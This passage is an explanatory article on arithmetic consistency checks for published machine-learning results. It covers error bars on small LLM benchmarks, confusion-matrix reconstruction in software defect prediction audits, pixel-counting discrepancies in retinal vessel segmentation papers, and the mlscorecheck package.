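If n runs have scores between 0 and 1 with mean m, their sample standard deviation is at most √(nm(1 − m)/(n − 1)). Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the squared scores add up to at most nm, the sum of the scores. The squared distances from the mean therefore add up to at most nm − nm². Dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root gives the limit.

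Only runs that score exactly 0 or 1 can reach the general formula's limit on the standard deviation, so the limit is very loose for real benchmarks. With three runs and a mean of 98%, it allows error bars up to 17.1 points, but the largest possible standard deviation is 3.5 points, from runs of 100%, 100% and 94%. For n runs whose mean m is at least 1 − 1/n, the largest possible standard deviation is √n × (1 − m). A result of 98.0 ± 5.0 over three runs is therefore impossible, even though it passes the general formula.

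A result such as 98.0 ± 3.0 can be correct even though its range extends above 100%. The standard deviation describes the average size of differences from the mean in both directions, so one low run can make it larger than the distance from the mean to 100%. Similarly, the 0.3 ± 1.1 above is correct even though its range extends below zero.

The DEBIT ("descriptive binary") test, also included in scrutiny, applies the same formula to data that consist only of zeros and ones. For such data the formula gives the exact standard deviation rather than a limit, so the mean and sample size fully determine the standard deviation.

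Answers to individual questions are zeros and ones, unlike accuracies averaged over runs, so DEBIT is useful when authors calculated the error bar from the questions of a single run. With 21 of 30 questions right, the standard deviation over questions is 46.6 points and the standard error is 8.5. Suppose a paper reports 70.0 ± 8.5 "over three runs". None of the four formulas gives 8.5 for three runs with that mean, but the standard error over 30 questions does. The error bar then measures how much the score depends on the choice of questions, not how much it differs between runs. DEBIT has few users, according to the changelog of the scrutiny package, and until August 2025 a rare bug in the package could make the test reject consistent numbers.

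SPRITE, another tool from psychology, searches for samples that match a reported mean and standard deviation. It starts with any sample that has the right mean, then moves pairs of values closer together or further apart until the standard deviation also matches. This is useful for 40 questionnaire answers, which have too many possible combinations to list, but it adds nothing for three runs, where a complete list is possible.

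The list itself can be useful, though. If a paper reports 43.3 ± 5.8 over three AIME runs and "±" is the sample standard deviation, the runs had either 12, 12 and 15 correct answers or 11, 14 and 14. A claim in the text that the best run reached 53.3%, or 16 correct answers, would contradict the table.

### Error bars that are possible but suspiciously small

An error bar of 1.9 on AIME passes every test above. Whether it is believable depends on how much scores normally vary between runs, which Hochlehnert and colleagues measured. They first evaluated nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using 20 random seeds for each. They report that the standard deviation across seeds ranges from 5 to 15 percentage points, but this is probably the gap between the best and worst seeds, because no standard deviation in their later ten-run table is above 9.0.

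The table is the better basis for comparison. For models that scored at least 20% on AIME, the standard deviations range from 3.1 to 8.9 points, with a median of 4.8, or about one and a half questions. On AMC'23 the median is 4.3. On MATH-500, which is much larger, the median is 0.8 over three runs, so ± 0.3 is ordinary there.

These values are smaller than they would be if each answer were a weighted coin flip. If a model had a 30% chance of solving each of 30 questions, its score would have a standard deviation of 8.4 points. Real models solve some questions nearly every time and others almost never, and those questions add little variation.

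One small error bar is weak evidence. If a model's true standard deviation is 4.8 points and its scores roughly follow a bell curve, three AIME runs will all get the same score about 4% of the time, and their error bar will be ± 1.9 or less about 27% of the time. A whole column of small error bars is stronger evidence, because ten models with that much variation would all show ± 1.9 or less in only about two tables out of a million. Even if all ten had a standard deviation of 3.1, like the steadiest model in the yardstick, this would happen in only about one table out of 500.

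Before suspecting that the numbers were invented, a checker should look at how the model produced its answers. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable next token, so changing the seed should have almost no effect and ± 0.0 is the expected result. Some of the papers that Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed used this setting. The standard error is also small when there are many runs. With a standard deviation of 4.8 points and the 64 answers per question that DeepSeek used, it is 0.6 points.

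A replication far outside the published error bar doesn't prove that the error bar is false. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters, and AIME averages differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Error bars from seeds on a single machine don't include this variation.

### What authors have to state

These checks would need much less guesswork if authors followed existing rules. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to fill in a checklist with each paper. In the 2024 version, authors must say whether the paper reports correctly defined error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance. Under its guidelines, they should state what varied between the runs, such as the initialization or the train/test split, and whether each error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. They should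 also explain how they calculated the error bars, for example with a formula or a library function. Authors can answer "no" and give a reason, so the checklist doesn't guarantee that a table can be checked.

The guidelines also warn against symmetric error bars that extend into impossible values, such as negative error rates. This advice concerns presentation, because the standard deviation behind such a bar can be correct. Hochlehnert and colleagues want papers on small benchmarks to give the standard deviation as well as the mean. Anaya suggests that authors put unrounded statistics in the supplementary material. On a 30-question exam, authors could print the number of correct answers in each run, which takes no more room than the mean and error bar.

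## Software defect prediction: rebuilding the confusion matrix

Papers on yes-or-no tasks usually report several scores that come from the same confusion matrix, so readers can check them against one another even when the test set is large. Software engineering researchers were using such checks to find errors in published results by 2012, four years before the GRIM test.

Their subject was software defect prediction. A defect predictor is a classifier that flags the modules of a program, such as files or classes, likely to contain faults, so that developers can test those first. The faulty modules are the positive cases.

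The early studies were hard to compare. Hall, Beecham and colleagues (2012), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Fault Prediction Performance in Software Engineering*, found 208 studies from 2000 to 2010, but only 36 gave enough detail about their context and methods to be included in the synthesis. Some studies also reported precision and recall, while others reported only an error rate. Accuracy is a poor basis for comparison because most modules are clean. In NASA's PC2 dataset, only 23 of 5,589 modules are faulty, so a classifier that labels every module clean is 99.6% accurate.

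Bowes, Hall and Gray (2012), in *Comparing the performance of fault prediction models which report multiple performance measures*, converted the published scores of 601 models from 42 studies back into confusion matrices so that they could calculate the same scores for every model. Some of the conversions failed or gave absurd results, often because the original paper contained an error or used an unusual definition.

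### From three scores to four cells

The method became known as DConfusion, after the software that Bowes, Hall and Gray (2014) describe in *DConfusion*. It works with proportions of the test set instead of counts. Let *d* be the share of modules that are faulty, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, which is the share of clean modules that the classifier wrongly flags. The four cells are then:

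- true positives: d × r
- false negatives: d × (1 − r)
- false positives: (1 − d) × f
- true negatives: (1 − d) × (1 − f)

If the paper also reports the precision *p*, the reader doesn't need to know *d* in advance. Precision is the true positives divided by everything flagged, so p = dr/(dr + (1 − d)f). Solving for *d* gives:

d = pf/(pf + r(1 − p))

Bowes and colleagues illustrate their method with a test set of 150 modules.

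| | Faulty | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 33 | 2 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 98 |

The precision (*p*) is 33/35, or 0.943, the recall (*r*) is 33/50, or 0.660, and the false-positive rate (*f*) is 2/100, or 0.020. A reader who has only these three scores can calculate *p* × *f* = 0.01886 and *r*(1 − *p*) = 0.03762, so *d* is 0.01886/0.05648, or 0.334. The four cells are then 0.220 true positives, 0.114 false negatives, 0.013 false positives and 0.653 true negatives, which match the real matrix to within 0.001.

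The check compares the share of faulty modules implied by the scores with the share in the dataset. Here 50 of the 150 modules are faulty, which is 0.333, so the scores and the dataset agree. If the paper had described a dataset with 10% faulty modules, they would disagree, because the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 0.79 instead of 0.94.

Precision, recall and false-positive rate can't reveal an error on their own, because any three values strictly between 0 and 1 produce a valid set of proportions. The checker also needs either the share of faulty modules or a fourth score to check them against. The checker doesn't need the size of the test set, and the method works as well on 150,000 modules as on 150.

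If the paper prints only two decimals (0.94, 0.66 and 0.02), rounding means the implied share could be anywhere from 24.5% to 39.6%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, since 0.02 can stand for anything from 0.015 to 0.025.

Other sets of three scores also work. With precision, recall and accuracy *a*, the implied share is p(1 − a)/(p − 2pr + r).

### Errors that the rebuilt matrices exposed

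The most striking case Bowes and colleagues found was a 2008 study by Elish and Elish, which was influential in promoting support vector machines (a type of classifier) for defect prediction. It reported precision of up to 0.94 and recall of at least 0.99 on four NASA datasets. Bowes and colleagues calculated the share of positive modules implied by the results and found that it was far higher than the actual share of faulty modules but almost exactly matched the share of clean ones.

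| Dataset | Reported precision | Reported recall | Implied share of positives | Faulty modules in dataset | Recall for faulty modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cm1 | 0.907 | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.097 | 0.03 |
| pc1 | 0.935 | 0.995 | 0.931 | 0.069 | 0.07 |
| kc1 | 0.850 | 0.994 | 0.846 | 0.154 | 0.03 |
| kc3 | 0.937 | 0.996 | 0.937 | 0.063 | about 0 |

The study had apparently reported how well the classifier recognized clean modules, which is easy when about nine in ten modules are clean. The last column, which Bowes and colleagues calculated from the rebuilt matrices, shows that the classifier found at most 7% of the faulty modules. Elish and Elish didn't answer several emails about this. But the agreement on all four datasets is strong evidence for this explanation, and other researchers who used the same settings got scores close to the recalculated ones.

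None of the original scores was arithmetically impossible. They were probably real results under the wrong label.

In another paper, the conversion failed because the authors had printed false alarms where they meant false positives, a typing error they confirmed by email. The conversion also went wrong for two papers that used non-standard definitions of familiar scores. Both papers included the definitions, so their results were not wrong, but a reader could easily misunderstand them.

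### The 2019 audit

The largest application of the method also began as an attempt to compare results. In *A Systematic Review of Unsupervised Learning Techniques for Software Defect Prediction*, Li, Shepperd and Guo (2019) examined whether classifiers that learn without labelled examples do as well as those that need them. When they rebuilt the matrices, a surprising number of results made no sense. Shepperd and colleagues then used these checks to audit 2,456 results from 49 papers, and added a check on the papers' statistical tests.

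They treated a result as inconsistent if it broke any of six rules.

| Rule: a result is inconsistent if ... | Results |
|---|---|
| 1. a score or cell is outside its possible range | 171 |
| 2. the implied share of faulty modules is zero | 7 |
| 3. the implied share differs from the reported share by more than 0.1 | 60 |
| 4. a recalculated score differs from the reported one by more than 0.05 | 3 |
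| 5. the equations for the matrix have no solution | 19 |
| 6. the paper contradicts itself in some other obvious way | 2 |
| Total | 262 |

A paper that reported an accuracy of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.90 would break rule 1. F1 combines precision and recall and equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives. An accuracy of 0.80 means that false positives and false negatives together make up 0.20 of the modules. For F1 to be 0.90, true positives must make up 0.90 of the modules. But true positives and true negatives together make up only 0.80, so the share of true negatives would have to be −0.10.

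Li and colleagues illustrate rule 5 with a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate (the share of faulty modules missed) of 0.24 each, reported with an overall error rate of 0.13. A classifier that is wrong on 24% of the clean modules and 24% of the faulty ones is wrong on 24% of all modules, not 13%. An example of rule 6 is a paper that lists 134 faulty modules in its data for the text editor JEdit but prints a matrix with only 61.

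Of the 1,633 results with enough information to rebuild a confusion matrix, 262 (16.0%) were inconsistent. This is a fairer figure than 10.7% of all 2,456 results, because the other 823 could not be checked.

Even this figure depends heavily on one paper, which contains 165 of the 262 inconsistencies. Those 165 probably share a cause, such as a mislabelled column. Without that paper, the rate among checkable results would be about 7%. The problem is more widespread when counted by paper, since 16 of the 35 papers with checkable results had at least one inconsistency.

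Li and colleagues also checked whether inconsistencies were more common in papers from publishers on lists of "predatory" ones, which critics accuse of publishing almost anything for a fee. Among checkable results, 73% of those from listed publishers were inconsistent, compared with 6% of the others. However, the paper with 165 inconsistencies accounts for nearly all of that gap. At least one inconsistency appeared in 6 of the 14 papers from listed publishers and 10 of the 21 others.

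The statistical check looked for papers that ran many significance tests without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a test has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, so 100 such tests will produce about five false findings unless the authors make the threshold stricter. Thirteen papers used significance tests, typically about 100 each. Twelve ran more than one, and seven of those did not correct the threshold or corrected it for only some of the tests.

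Of the 49 papers, 22 had a demonstrable error. Sixteen had inconsistent matrices and seven had statistical errors, including one that had both. Shepperd and colleagues did not establish what caused the inconsistencies but planned to raise them with the papers' authors.

### Averaging over folds and false alarms

Some of the 262 results may be correct. Fazekas and Kovács object that DConfusion doesn't account for averaging or for how rounding errors carry through the calculation, so it can flag correct results. The objection matters here because most of the audited results came from cross-validation. Li and colleagues counted 2,102 such results out of 2,348 in one version of the review.

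Suppose researchers split a dataset with 20% faulty modules into two folds of 100 modules each. The classifier flags few modules as faulty in one fold and many more in the other.

| | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold 1 | 6 | 0 | 14 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Fold 2 | 16 | 24 | 4 | 56 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Average of the folds | | | | | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
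| Both folds pooled | 22 | 24 | 18 | 136 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

If the paper prints the averages, the formula implies that 39% of modules are faulty. This is 19 percentage points too high and breaks rule 3, although every number in the paper is correct. The unrounded pooled scores give exactly 20%.

Precision alone causes the false alarm. When folds have the same size and the same number of faulty modules, the average recall, false-positive rate and accuracy equal the pooled values. The average precision can differ from its pooled value because its denominator, the number of modules the classifier flags, varies between folds. A mismatch that depends on precision is therefore weaker evidence than one that depends only on the other three scores.

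Averaging over folds can't explain every inconsistency. An accuracy of 0.80 with an F1 of 0.90, for example, is impossible even for averages. The highest F1 possible at accuracy *a* is 2a/(1 + a), or about 0.89 when *a* is 0.80. Because this function is concave, the average F1 over several folds can't exceed the limit for their average accuracy.

Rounding can cause false alarms too. Suppose a paper prints a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.50 and a false-positive rate of 0.00. The formula gives an implied share of zero, which breaks rule 2. But if the false-positive rate before rounding was 0.004, the implied share is 6.7%, which is ordinary. Similarly, one rebuilt cell in the kc3 row of the support-vector study is −0.0002, but it becomes positive if the true accuracy was 0.93285 instead of the printed 0.9328.

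Bowes and colleagues warned that averaging could make their calculations slightly inaccurate, and they blamed rounding for the negative cell. The later article on *DConfusion* includes a test of the conversion on cross-validated predictions. Shepperd and colleagues state that the software handles rounding errors. The wide tolerances in rules 3 and 4 must have prevented many false alarms, but they also let real errors through. For example, if 5% of the modules in a dataset are faulty, an implied share of 14% still passes rule 3.

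The 262 results are therefore best treated as needing an explanation. Shepperd and colleagues don't report how many would still be inconsistent after allowing for averaging. Fazekas and Kovács avoid the problem by searching for whole-number matrices that fit the scores and treating averages separately.

### Arithmetic slips in the audit

The audit's own numbers are also inconsistent. The preprint by Shepperd and colleagues reports 823 uncheckable results in the text but 715 in a table. Comparing the two versions of the review by Li and colleagues shows where the 715 came from.

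| | Papers | Results | Inconsistent | Consistent | Uncheckable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 48-paper version | 48 | 2,348 | 262 | 1,371 | 715 |
| Li and colleagues, 49-paper version | 49 | 2,456 | 262 | 1,371 | 823 |
| Shepperd and colleagues, table | 49 | 2,456 | 262 | 1,479 | 715 |

The two versions of the review differ by 108 uncheckable results. The table in the audit evidently combines the total for 49 papers with the uncheckable count for 48. Somebody then seems to have calculated the number of consistent results by subtraction, which counted the 108 uncheckable results as consistent. This error would lower the inconsistency rate among checkable results from 16.0% to 15.0%.

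The preprint also states that "22 out of 35 papers" contained errors, but the correct figure is 22 of 49, which it gives elsewhere. The 35 are the papers with checkable matrices, and the preprint's own table lists errors in 19 of them. The other three papers with errors were among the 14 with uncheckable matrices, although the text mentions only one there. Shepperd and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings also gives 22 of 49, with 16 matrix inconsistencies and seven statistical errors, and those numbers are consistent.

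The related papers contain similar slips. The abstract of the 48-paper version of the review gives 705 uncheckable results instead of 715. Bowes and colleagues converted one study's error rates into a matrix equivalent to 52 false positives and 32 false negatives among 520 modules, but the rates they list for that study correspond to 54 and 30.

None of these mistakes changes a conclusion, and it would be silly to suspect misconduct. Experts on exactly this kind of error made them, so a single slip of this size in another paper is weak evidence of anything except carelessness.

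### Incomplete reporting and the 2026 audit

The checkers in the 2019 audit could not rebuild a confusion matrix for a third of the results. A common obstacle is the area under the curve, which summarizes a classifier's performance over all possible thresholds for flagging a module. A confusion matrix describes performance at one threshold, so it cannot be derived from the area. Of the 823 uncheckable results, 781 came from publishers that were not on the lists of disreputable publishers.

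Incomplete reporting also makes error rates hard to compare, because a paper that prints only one score per model will almost never fail the test, while one that prints five can fail in several ways. The 16% rate applies to authors who reported enough to be checked, and the rate among the others could be higher or lower.

A newer audit by some of the same researchers doesn't settle this. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 101 papers from 2019 to 2023. They estimate that about 1,585 such experiments exist for that period. They looked for nine kinds of issue and found 427 issues, with a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none.

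Most of those 427 issues are not errors in the numbers. The most common was a missing link to the code, in 82 papers. Sixty-eight papers used scores that the auditors consider unsuitable, such as accuracy on datasets with few faulty modules, and 50 were behind a paywall. Destefanis and colleagues did not test whether the reported scores fitted a confusion matrix, which they name as a limitation. The audit therefore provides no newer figure to compare with the 16%, and its finding that 100 of 101 papers had issues doesn't mean that 100 papers had inconsistent results.

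The two audits overlap mainly in checking whether papers corrected for multiple significance tests. In the newer sample, 18 of the 46 papers that used significance tests did not, compared with 7 of 13 in the older one. This may be an improvement, but the older sample is very small and covers only papers that tried unsupervised methods.

Two of the 101 papers contained phrases such as "novel insects", which must have meant "new bugs". Such phrases usually come from software that rewords copied text to evade plagiarism detectors, and they are a common sign of a paper mill, a business that produces fake papers. A matrix test would have been particularly interesting on these two.

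The newer audit also contains small errors. It reports that 16.8% of papers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, but 17 of 97 is 17.5%. The printed figure is 17 divided by 101, the size of the whole sample. The audit also lists 50 paywalled papers in one table and 49 in another.

Destefanis and colleagues recommend that authors publish all their confusion matrices. For a single test set, this takes four whole numbers per result, and readers can then calculate nearly any score without reconstructing the matrix. With cross-validation, authors would need to publish a matrix for each fold so that readers could also check the averages.

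## Retinal vessel segmentation: a hidden difference in what was counted

Checks on the confusion matrix can also reveal how authors calculated their scores. *A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2022) used them to show that papers testing on the same 20 photographs of the eye had counted different pixels.

Retinal vessel segmentation means marking the blood vessels in a photograph of the retina. The software labels every pixel as vessel or background, so it is a yes-or-no classifier whose test cases are pixels, with vessel pixels as the positives. Medical papers call recall *sensitivity* and usually report it with accuracy and *specificity*, the share of background pixels labelled correctly (one minus the false-positive rate).

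The standard test images come from DRIVE, a dataset of 40 photographs from a Dutch screening programme for diabetic eye disease. The dataset has a fixed split of 20 training and 20 test images, and a person marked the vessels by hand to provide the correct answers. Because everybody uses the same test images, authors usually copy rival methods' scores from earlier papers and rank their own method against them.

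### The black border

A retinal photograph is a bright disk on a black rectangle. The disk is called the *field of view*, and DRIVE includes a mask marking it for each image. Some authors count only the pixels inside the disk, while others count the whole rectangle. According to Fazekas and Kovács, most papers omit this detail.

The choice matters because the border contains no vessels, and even a poor program can label black pixels as background. In one DRIVE test image that Kovács and Fazekas use as an example, the field of view has 29,412 vessel pixels and 194,965 background pixels. The whole image is 584 by 565 pixels, so the border adds 105,583 background pixels, or 32% of the image's pixels. Suppose a program finds 23,000 of the vessel pixels and wrongly marks 5,000 background pixels as vessel, all inside the field of view.

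| | Field of view only | All pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel pixels | 29,412 | 29,412 |
| Background pixels | 194,965 | 300,548 |
| Sensitivity | 0.7820 | 0.7820 |
| Specificity | 0.9744 | 0.9834 |
| Accuracy | 0.9491 | 0.9654 |

Both columns are computed from the same output, but counting the border raises the accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. A program that marked no vessels would be 86.9% accurate inside the disk and 91.1% accurate on the whole image.

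The effect is just as large for human annotators. DRIVE includes a second person's markings of the test images, and their accuracy against the first person's markings is 0.9473 in the field of view and 0.9636 on all pixels.

### Inferring the region from the scores

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of vessel and background pixels. As in defect prediction, readers can therefore calculate the share of positives, *d*, from the scores:

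d = (specificity − accuracy)/(specificity − sensitivity)

The scores in the first column of the table give *d* = 0.0253/0.1924, or 13.1%, which is the true share of vessel pixels inside the disk. Those in the second column give 0.0180/0.2014, or 8.9%, which is the true share in the whole image. A reader can therefore tell which pixels the authors counted even if they don't report it.

With only two decimals (0.78, 0.97 and 0.95 for the first column), the implied share could be anywhere from 5% to 16%, which includes both possibilities.

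With so many pixels, a granularity check on one score would be useless, but the scores can still be checked against each other. Suppose we test the table's all-pixel scores as if they covered only the field of view. The sensitivity implies that the program found about 23,000 vessel pixels. The specificity then implies between 191,719 and 191,738 correctly labelled background pixels, but the accuracy implies about 193,600. Rounding can't explain a difference of nearly 1,900 pixels.

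### The audit of 100 papers

Kovács and Fazekas tested the 100 most cited papers on retinal vessel segmentation under both assumptions. The scores in 36 papers were consistent with counting only the pixels in the field of view, those in 28 with counting all pixels, and those in the other 36 with neither.

The rankings in 91 of the 100 papers were therefore unsound, because they were based on scores that were not comparable. Ten review articles had the same problem. Together, these apparently account for the "100+ papers" in the study's subtitle. Later summaries by the same researchers are less exact. Fazekas and Kovács give the share of papers that fitted neither assumption as "approximately 30%" and describe the ranking problem as affecting all 100.

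Mixing the two ways of counting favoured authors who included the border. Suppose one method has an accuracy of 0.9582 in the field of view and another has 0.9440. If the second method's accuracy is instead calculated over all pixels, it rises to about 0.961, and the second method appears more accurate than the first.

To compare the methods fairly, Kovács and Fazekas adjusted the scores for the difference in region. For accuracy, dividing the error rate on all pixels by the share of pixels inside the disk gives the error rate in the field of view, because the border adds correct answers but no errors. For the second annotator, 0.0364 divided by 0.69 is about 0.053, which matches the accuracy of 0.9473. The adjustment assumes that the program labelled the border correctly, which is reasonable for black pixels but can't be confirmed from the scores.

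After the adjustment, the best published accuracy within the field of view was 0.9582, about one percentage point above the second annotator's. Counting the border adds 1.6 points to that annotator's score, which is more than the gap between the annotator and the best program.

The 36 papers that fitted neither assumption are harder to interpret. Some may contain typing errors or faulty calculations. Others may have used resized images, a different mask or the second person's markings as the correct answers, any of which changes the counts. Their scores shouldn't appear in a ranking until somebody finds out how the authors calculated them.

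### The exact test on one confusion matrix

Fazekas and Kovács later generalized the method into a test for any yes-or-no task with one test set. Let *p* and *n* be the numbers of positives and negatives, and *tp* and *tn* the unknown numbers of true positives and true negatives. The scores are consistent with the experiment if there are whole numbers *tp* from 0 to *p* and *tn* from 0 to *n* such that, for every reported score *v*,

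v − ε ≤ f(tp, tn, p, n) ≤ v + ε

Here *f* is the formula for that score, and ε is the rounding margin, normally half a unit in the last printed digit.

The obvious method is to try all (p + 1) × (n + 1) pairs, as in the earlier example with 91,001 matrices. Fazekas and Kovács consider this practical for up to about 10,000 test cases. The retinal image above has about 5.7 billion pairs, even without the border.

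Their faster version tries only the values of *tp* and solves each score's formula for *tn*:

- accuracy *a*: tn = a(p + n) − tp
- specificity *s*: tn = s × n
- precision *q*: tn = n + tp − tp/q
- F1 score *F*: tn = p + n + tp − 2tp/F

Each score is rounded, so each formula gives a range for *tn* instead of a single value. Sensitivity doesn't depend on *tn*, so it only limits which values of *tp* are possible. For each possible *tp*, the program looks for a whole number from 0 to *n* that lies in all the ranges. If it finds one, the scores are possible and the search stops. If no value of *tp* works, the scores are inconsistent with the experiment.

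Some formulas, such as the one for the Matthews correlation coefficient, have two solutions, so the program must check two ranges. If there are fewer negatives than positives, it tries the values of *tn* and solves for *tp* instead. The number of steps is therefore proportional to the size of the smaller class. For the retinal image, this means 29,413 steps instead of 5.7 billion.

In a small example from *mlscorecheck*, a test set has 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, and the paper reports an accuracy of 0.8464 and an F1 of 0.4894. The table shows three of the 101 steps.

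| *tp* | *tn* according to accuracy | *tn* according to F1 | Whole number in both ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 850.99 to 851.10 | 853.04 to 853.10 | none |
| 81 | 849.99 to 850.10 | 849.95 to 850.02 | 850 |
| 82 | 848.99 to 849.10 | 846.86 to 846.93 | none |

The scores are possible, and the matrix has 81 true positives and 850 true negatives. The example's sensitivity of 0.81 agrees with the matrix.

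Now suppose the accuracy is 0.8473 instead. That score is possible on its own, because 932 correct answers out of 1,100 give it. But this leaves 168 errors, and with that many errors, 80 true positives would give an F1 of 0.4878 and 81 would give 0.4909. No confusion matrix with 168 errors gives an F1 of 0.4894, so the two scores can't both be right.

The test would also have caught a mistake in the article that introduced it. One of Fazekas and Kovács's examples has 1,000 positives, 6,000 negatives and a reported accuracy of 0.6801. They give two solutions, one with 743 true positives and 4,031 true negatives, and the other with one more true negative. But 743 and 4,031 add up to 4,774, which gives an accuracy of 0.682. The reported accuracy was evidently meant to be 0.6821, since that value gives exactly these two solutions and the printed value gives none. The mistake appears in both the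 preprint and the journal version.

Another of their examples has 40 positives, 70 negatives and an accuracy of 0.927. For 30 true positives, they calculate 72 true negatives, without mentioning that this is more than the 70 negatives. The program's last step, which checks that *tn* is no larger than *n*, would reject this value.

### What "no false positives" depends on

A failed test proves that the scores contradict the assumed experiment, but the paper may still be correct if the checker's assumptions are wrong. Fazekas and Kovács's statement that the test can't produce false alarms is therefore true only in a narrow sense.

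The most important assumption is that *p* and *n* are right. *Overview of Deep Learning Methods for Retinal Vessel Segmentation* (2023) gives DRIVE's image size as 768 by 584 pixels, which was the size before the dataset's makers cropped the images. Anyone who used this size would count 448,512 pixels per image instead of 329,960 and would reject correct scores.

Other retinal datasets are less suitable for the test because a slightly different field-of-view mask changes *n*, and some datasets don't supply one. *RSF-Conv* (2023), a paper on a vessel-marking method, notes that STARE and CHASE_DB1 come without masks, so its authors had to create their own.

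The authors must also have used the standard formulas. Fazekas and Kovács ran into this problem when they tried the test on software that classifies photographs of skin lesions. They took the ten most cited papers from a survey of work up to 2021. One was about a different task, and two gave too little detail. The results for the other seven varied widely:

| Papers | Sets of scores that failed | Likely explanation |
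|---|---|---|
| Two | none | |
| Three | 1 of 18, 3 of 27, 2 of 32 | typing errors |
| One | 4 of 8 | unusual weighting |
| One | 20 of 20 | unknown |

The paper with four failures calculated each score twice, once with each class as the positive one, and averaged the two, weighting by class size. Sensitivity for the negative class is ordinary specificity, so this weighted "sensitivity" equals the accuracy. The paper explains the weighting, and with those definitions the scores are possible. Fazekas and Kovács still count them as inconsistent with the usual meaning of the terms. This inconsistency is a good reason to keep the scores out of a ranking, but the paper contains no arithmetic mistake.

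Nobody has explained the paper in which all 20 sets failed. Some of its accuracies were higher than both the sensitivity and the specificity, which is impossible because accuracy is a weighted average of the two. Fazekas and Kovács tried swapping accuracy with specificity and comparing different classes, but the scores still didn't fit the stated test images.

Rounding can also cause a false alarm. In the worked example, the precision is 81/231, or 0.3506. If the authors had calculated F1 from a precision rounded to 0.35, they would have printed 0.4888 instead of 0.4894. The test would then report an inconsistency, even though the experiment and the other scores were fine.

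Finally, the scores must come from a single confusion matrix. This can be the sum of the matrices for several images, in which case the same test works with the total *p* and *n*. Scores averaged over images or folds need a different test.

### How many errors the test misses

Scores that pass the test may still be wrong. To measure how often this happens, Fazekas and Kovács simulated the smallest possible typing error, a change of one in the last digit of the accuracy, on the skin-lesion test sets. With three or more decimals, the test caught almost every error because these sets are small. The ISIC2016 set, for example, has 379 images, so accuracy changes in steps of 0.0026, and a change of 0.001 almost always gives an impossible value.

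The test is less sensitive on large test sets. On a DRIVE image with all 329,960 pixels counted, a change of 0.0001 in the accuracy corresponds to 33 pixels. Rounding the specificity and sensitivity introduces an uncertainty of about the same size, so the test would miss roughly half of the errors this small. It can still show whether the pixels counted were those in the field of view or the whole image, because the two counts differ by thousands of pixels.

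### The mlscorecheck package

The *mlscorecheck* package has 17 test functions: ten for yes-or-no tasks, six for tasks with more than two classes and one for regression. For a single confusion matrix, it supports 20 scores, including accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, precision, F1, balanced accuracy, Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient. For scores averaged over folds or datasets, it supports only accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy.

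The multiclass functions treat each class in turn as the positive one, which gives one confusion matrix per class. *Micro-averaging* adds these matrices together and then calculates the scores, so the package can use the exact test with all 20 scores. *Macro-averaging* calculates a score for each class and then averages the results, and the package again supports only four scores.

Micro-averaged accuracy can be misleading. mlscorecheck's documentation page *Binary classification* has an example with 190 test cases in three classes. The sensitivity is 0.2737, so the classifier got 52 cases right. Each of the 138 mistakes counts as a false negative for one class and a false positive for another. The three one-vs-rest confusion matrices, one per class, have 570 entries in total, including 52 true positives and 242 true negatives, so the accuracy is 294/570, or 0.5158. Most people would call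 this classifier 27% accurate, but entering 0.2737 as the accuracy would make the check wrongly report an inconsistency.

Regression has no confusion matrix. The function can instead check that the mean absolute error doesn't exceed the root mean squared error, and that the mean squared error is consistent with r², the share of variation in the true values that the model explains. r² equals one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true values. If that variance is 4.0 and the mean squared error is 1.0, r² must be 0.75.

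The package also includes ready-made checks for ten public medical datasets, seven of them retinal, so users don't have to look up *p* and *n*. For a DRIVE image, it tests the scores against both the field of view and all pixels. It is safer to read the two results directly, because an example on the mlscorecheck *Retina image processing* page has a misleading explanation. The output shows an inconsistency for the field of view but none for all pixels, yet the text below it says that the scores fit no reasonable method.

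### Evaluation practice since the audit

Some papers now avoid the problem. *RSF-Conv* calculated every score inside the field of view, for both its own method and its rivals, and stated this. But in the same year, *Overview of Deep Learning Methods for Retinal Vessel Segmentation* still described comparisons on DRIVE as "mostly consistent" because of the fixed test set, although the 2022 audit had found the opposite.

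By October 2026 the field still had no common evaluation method. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Selection of Retinal Vessel Segmentation Pipelines*, find that results are hard to compare across studies because datasets, preprocessing, thresholds and evaluation protocols differ. They ran five programs themselves on 244 images from six datasets rather than rely on published scores. They left out DRIVE because one of the programs had been trained on it. They report accuracy only as background.

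These papers are only examples, and somebody would have to repeat the 2022 audit to find out how many authors now state which pixels they counted. The question matters less for the scores that Yan and colleagues prefer. F1 doesn't use true negatives, so a correctly labelled border doesn't affect it. The program in the first table has an F1 of 0.801 with or without the border. The same applies to *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the number of correctly marked vessel pixels divided by the number that either the program or the person marked.

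If a paper reports only F1 and IoU, readers can't tell which pixels were counted, but they can still check the two scores against each other. On a single image, IoU equals F1/(2 − F1), whatever the image's size. In the benchmark by Yan and colleagues, the program with the highest mean F1 has a mean F1 of 0.77 and a mean IoU of 0.63. The formula gives an IoU of 0.626 for an F1 of 0.77. Averaging over images can raise the mean IoU above that value but can't lower it, so the two reported scores are compatible.

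## Predicting premature birth: scores averaged over folds

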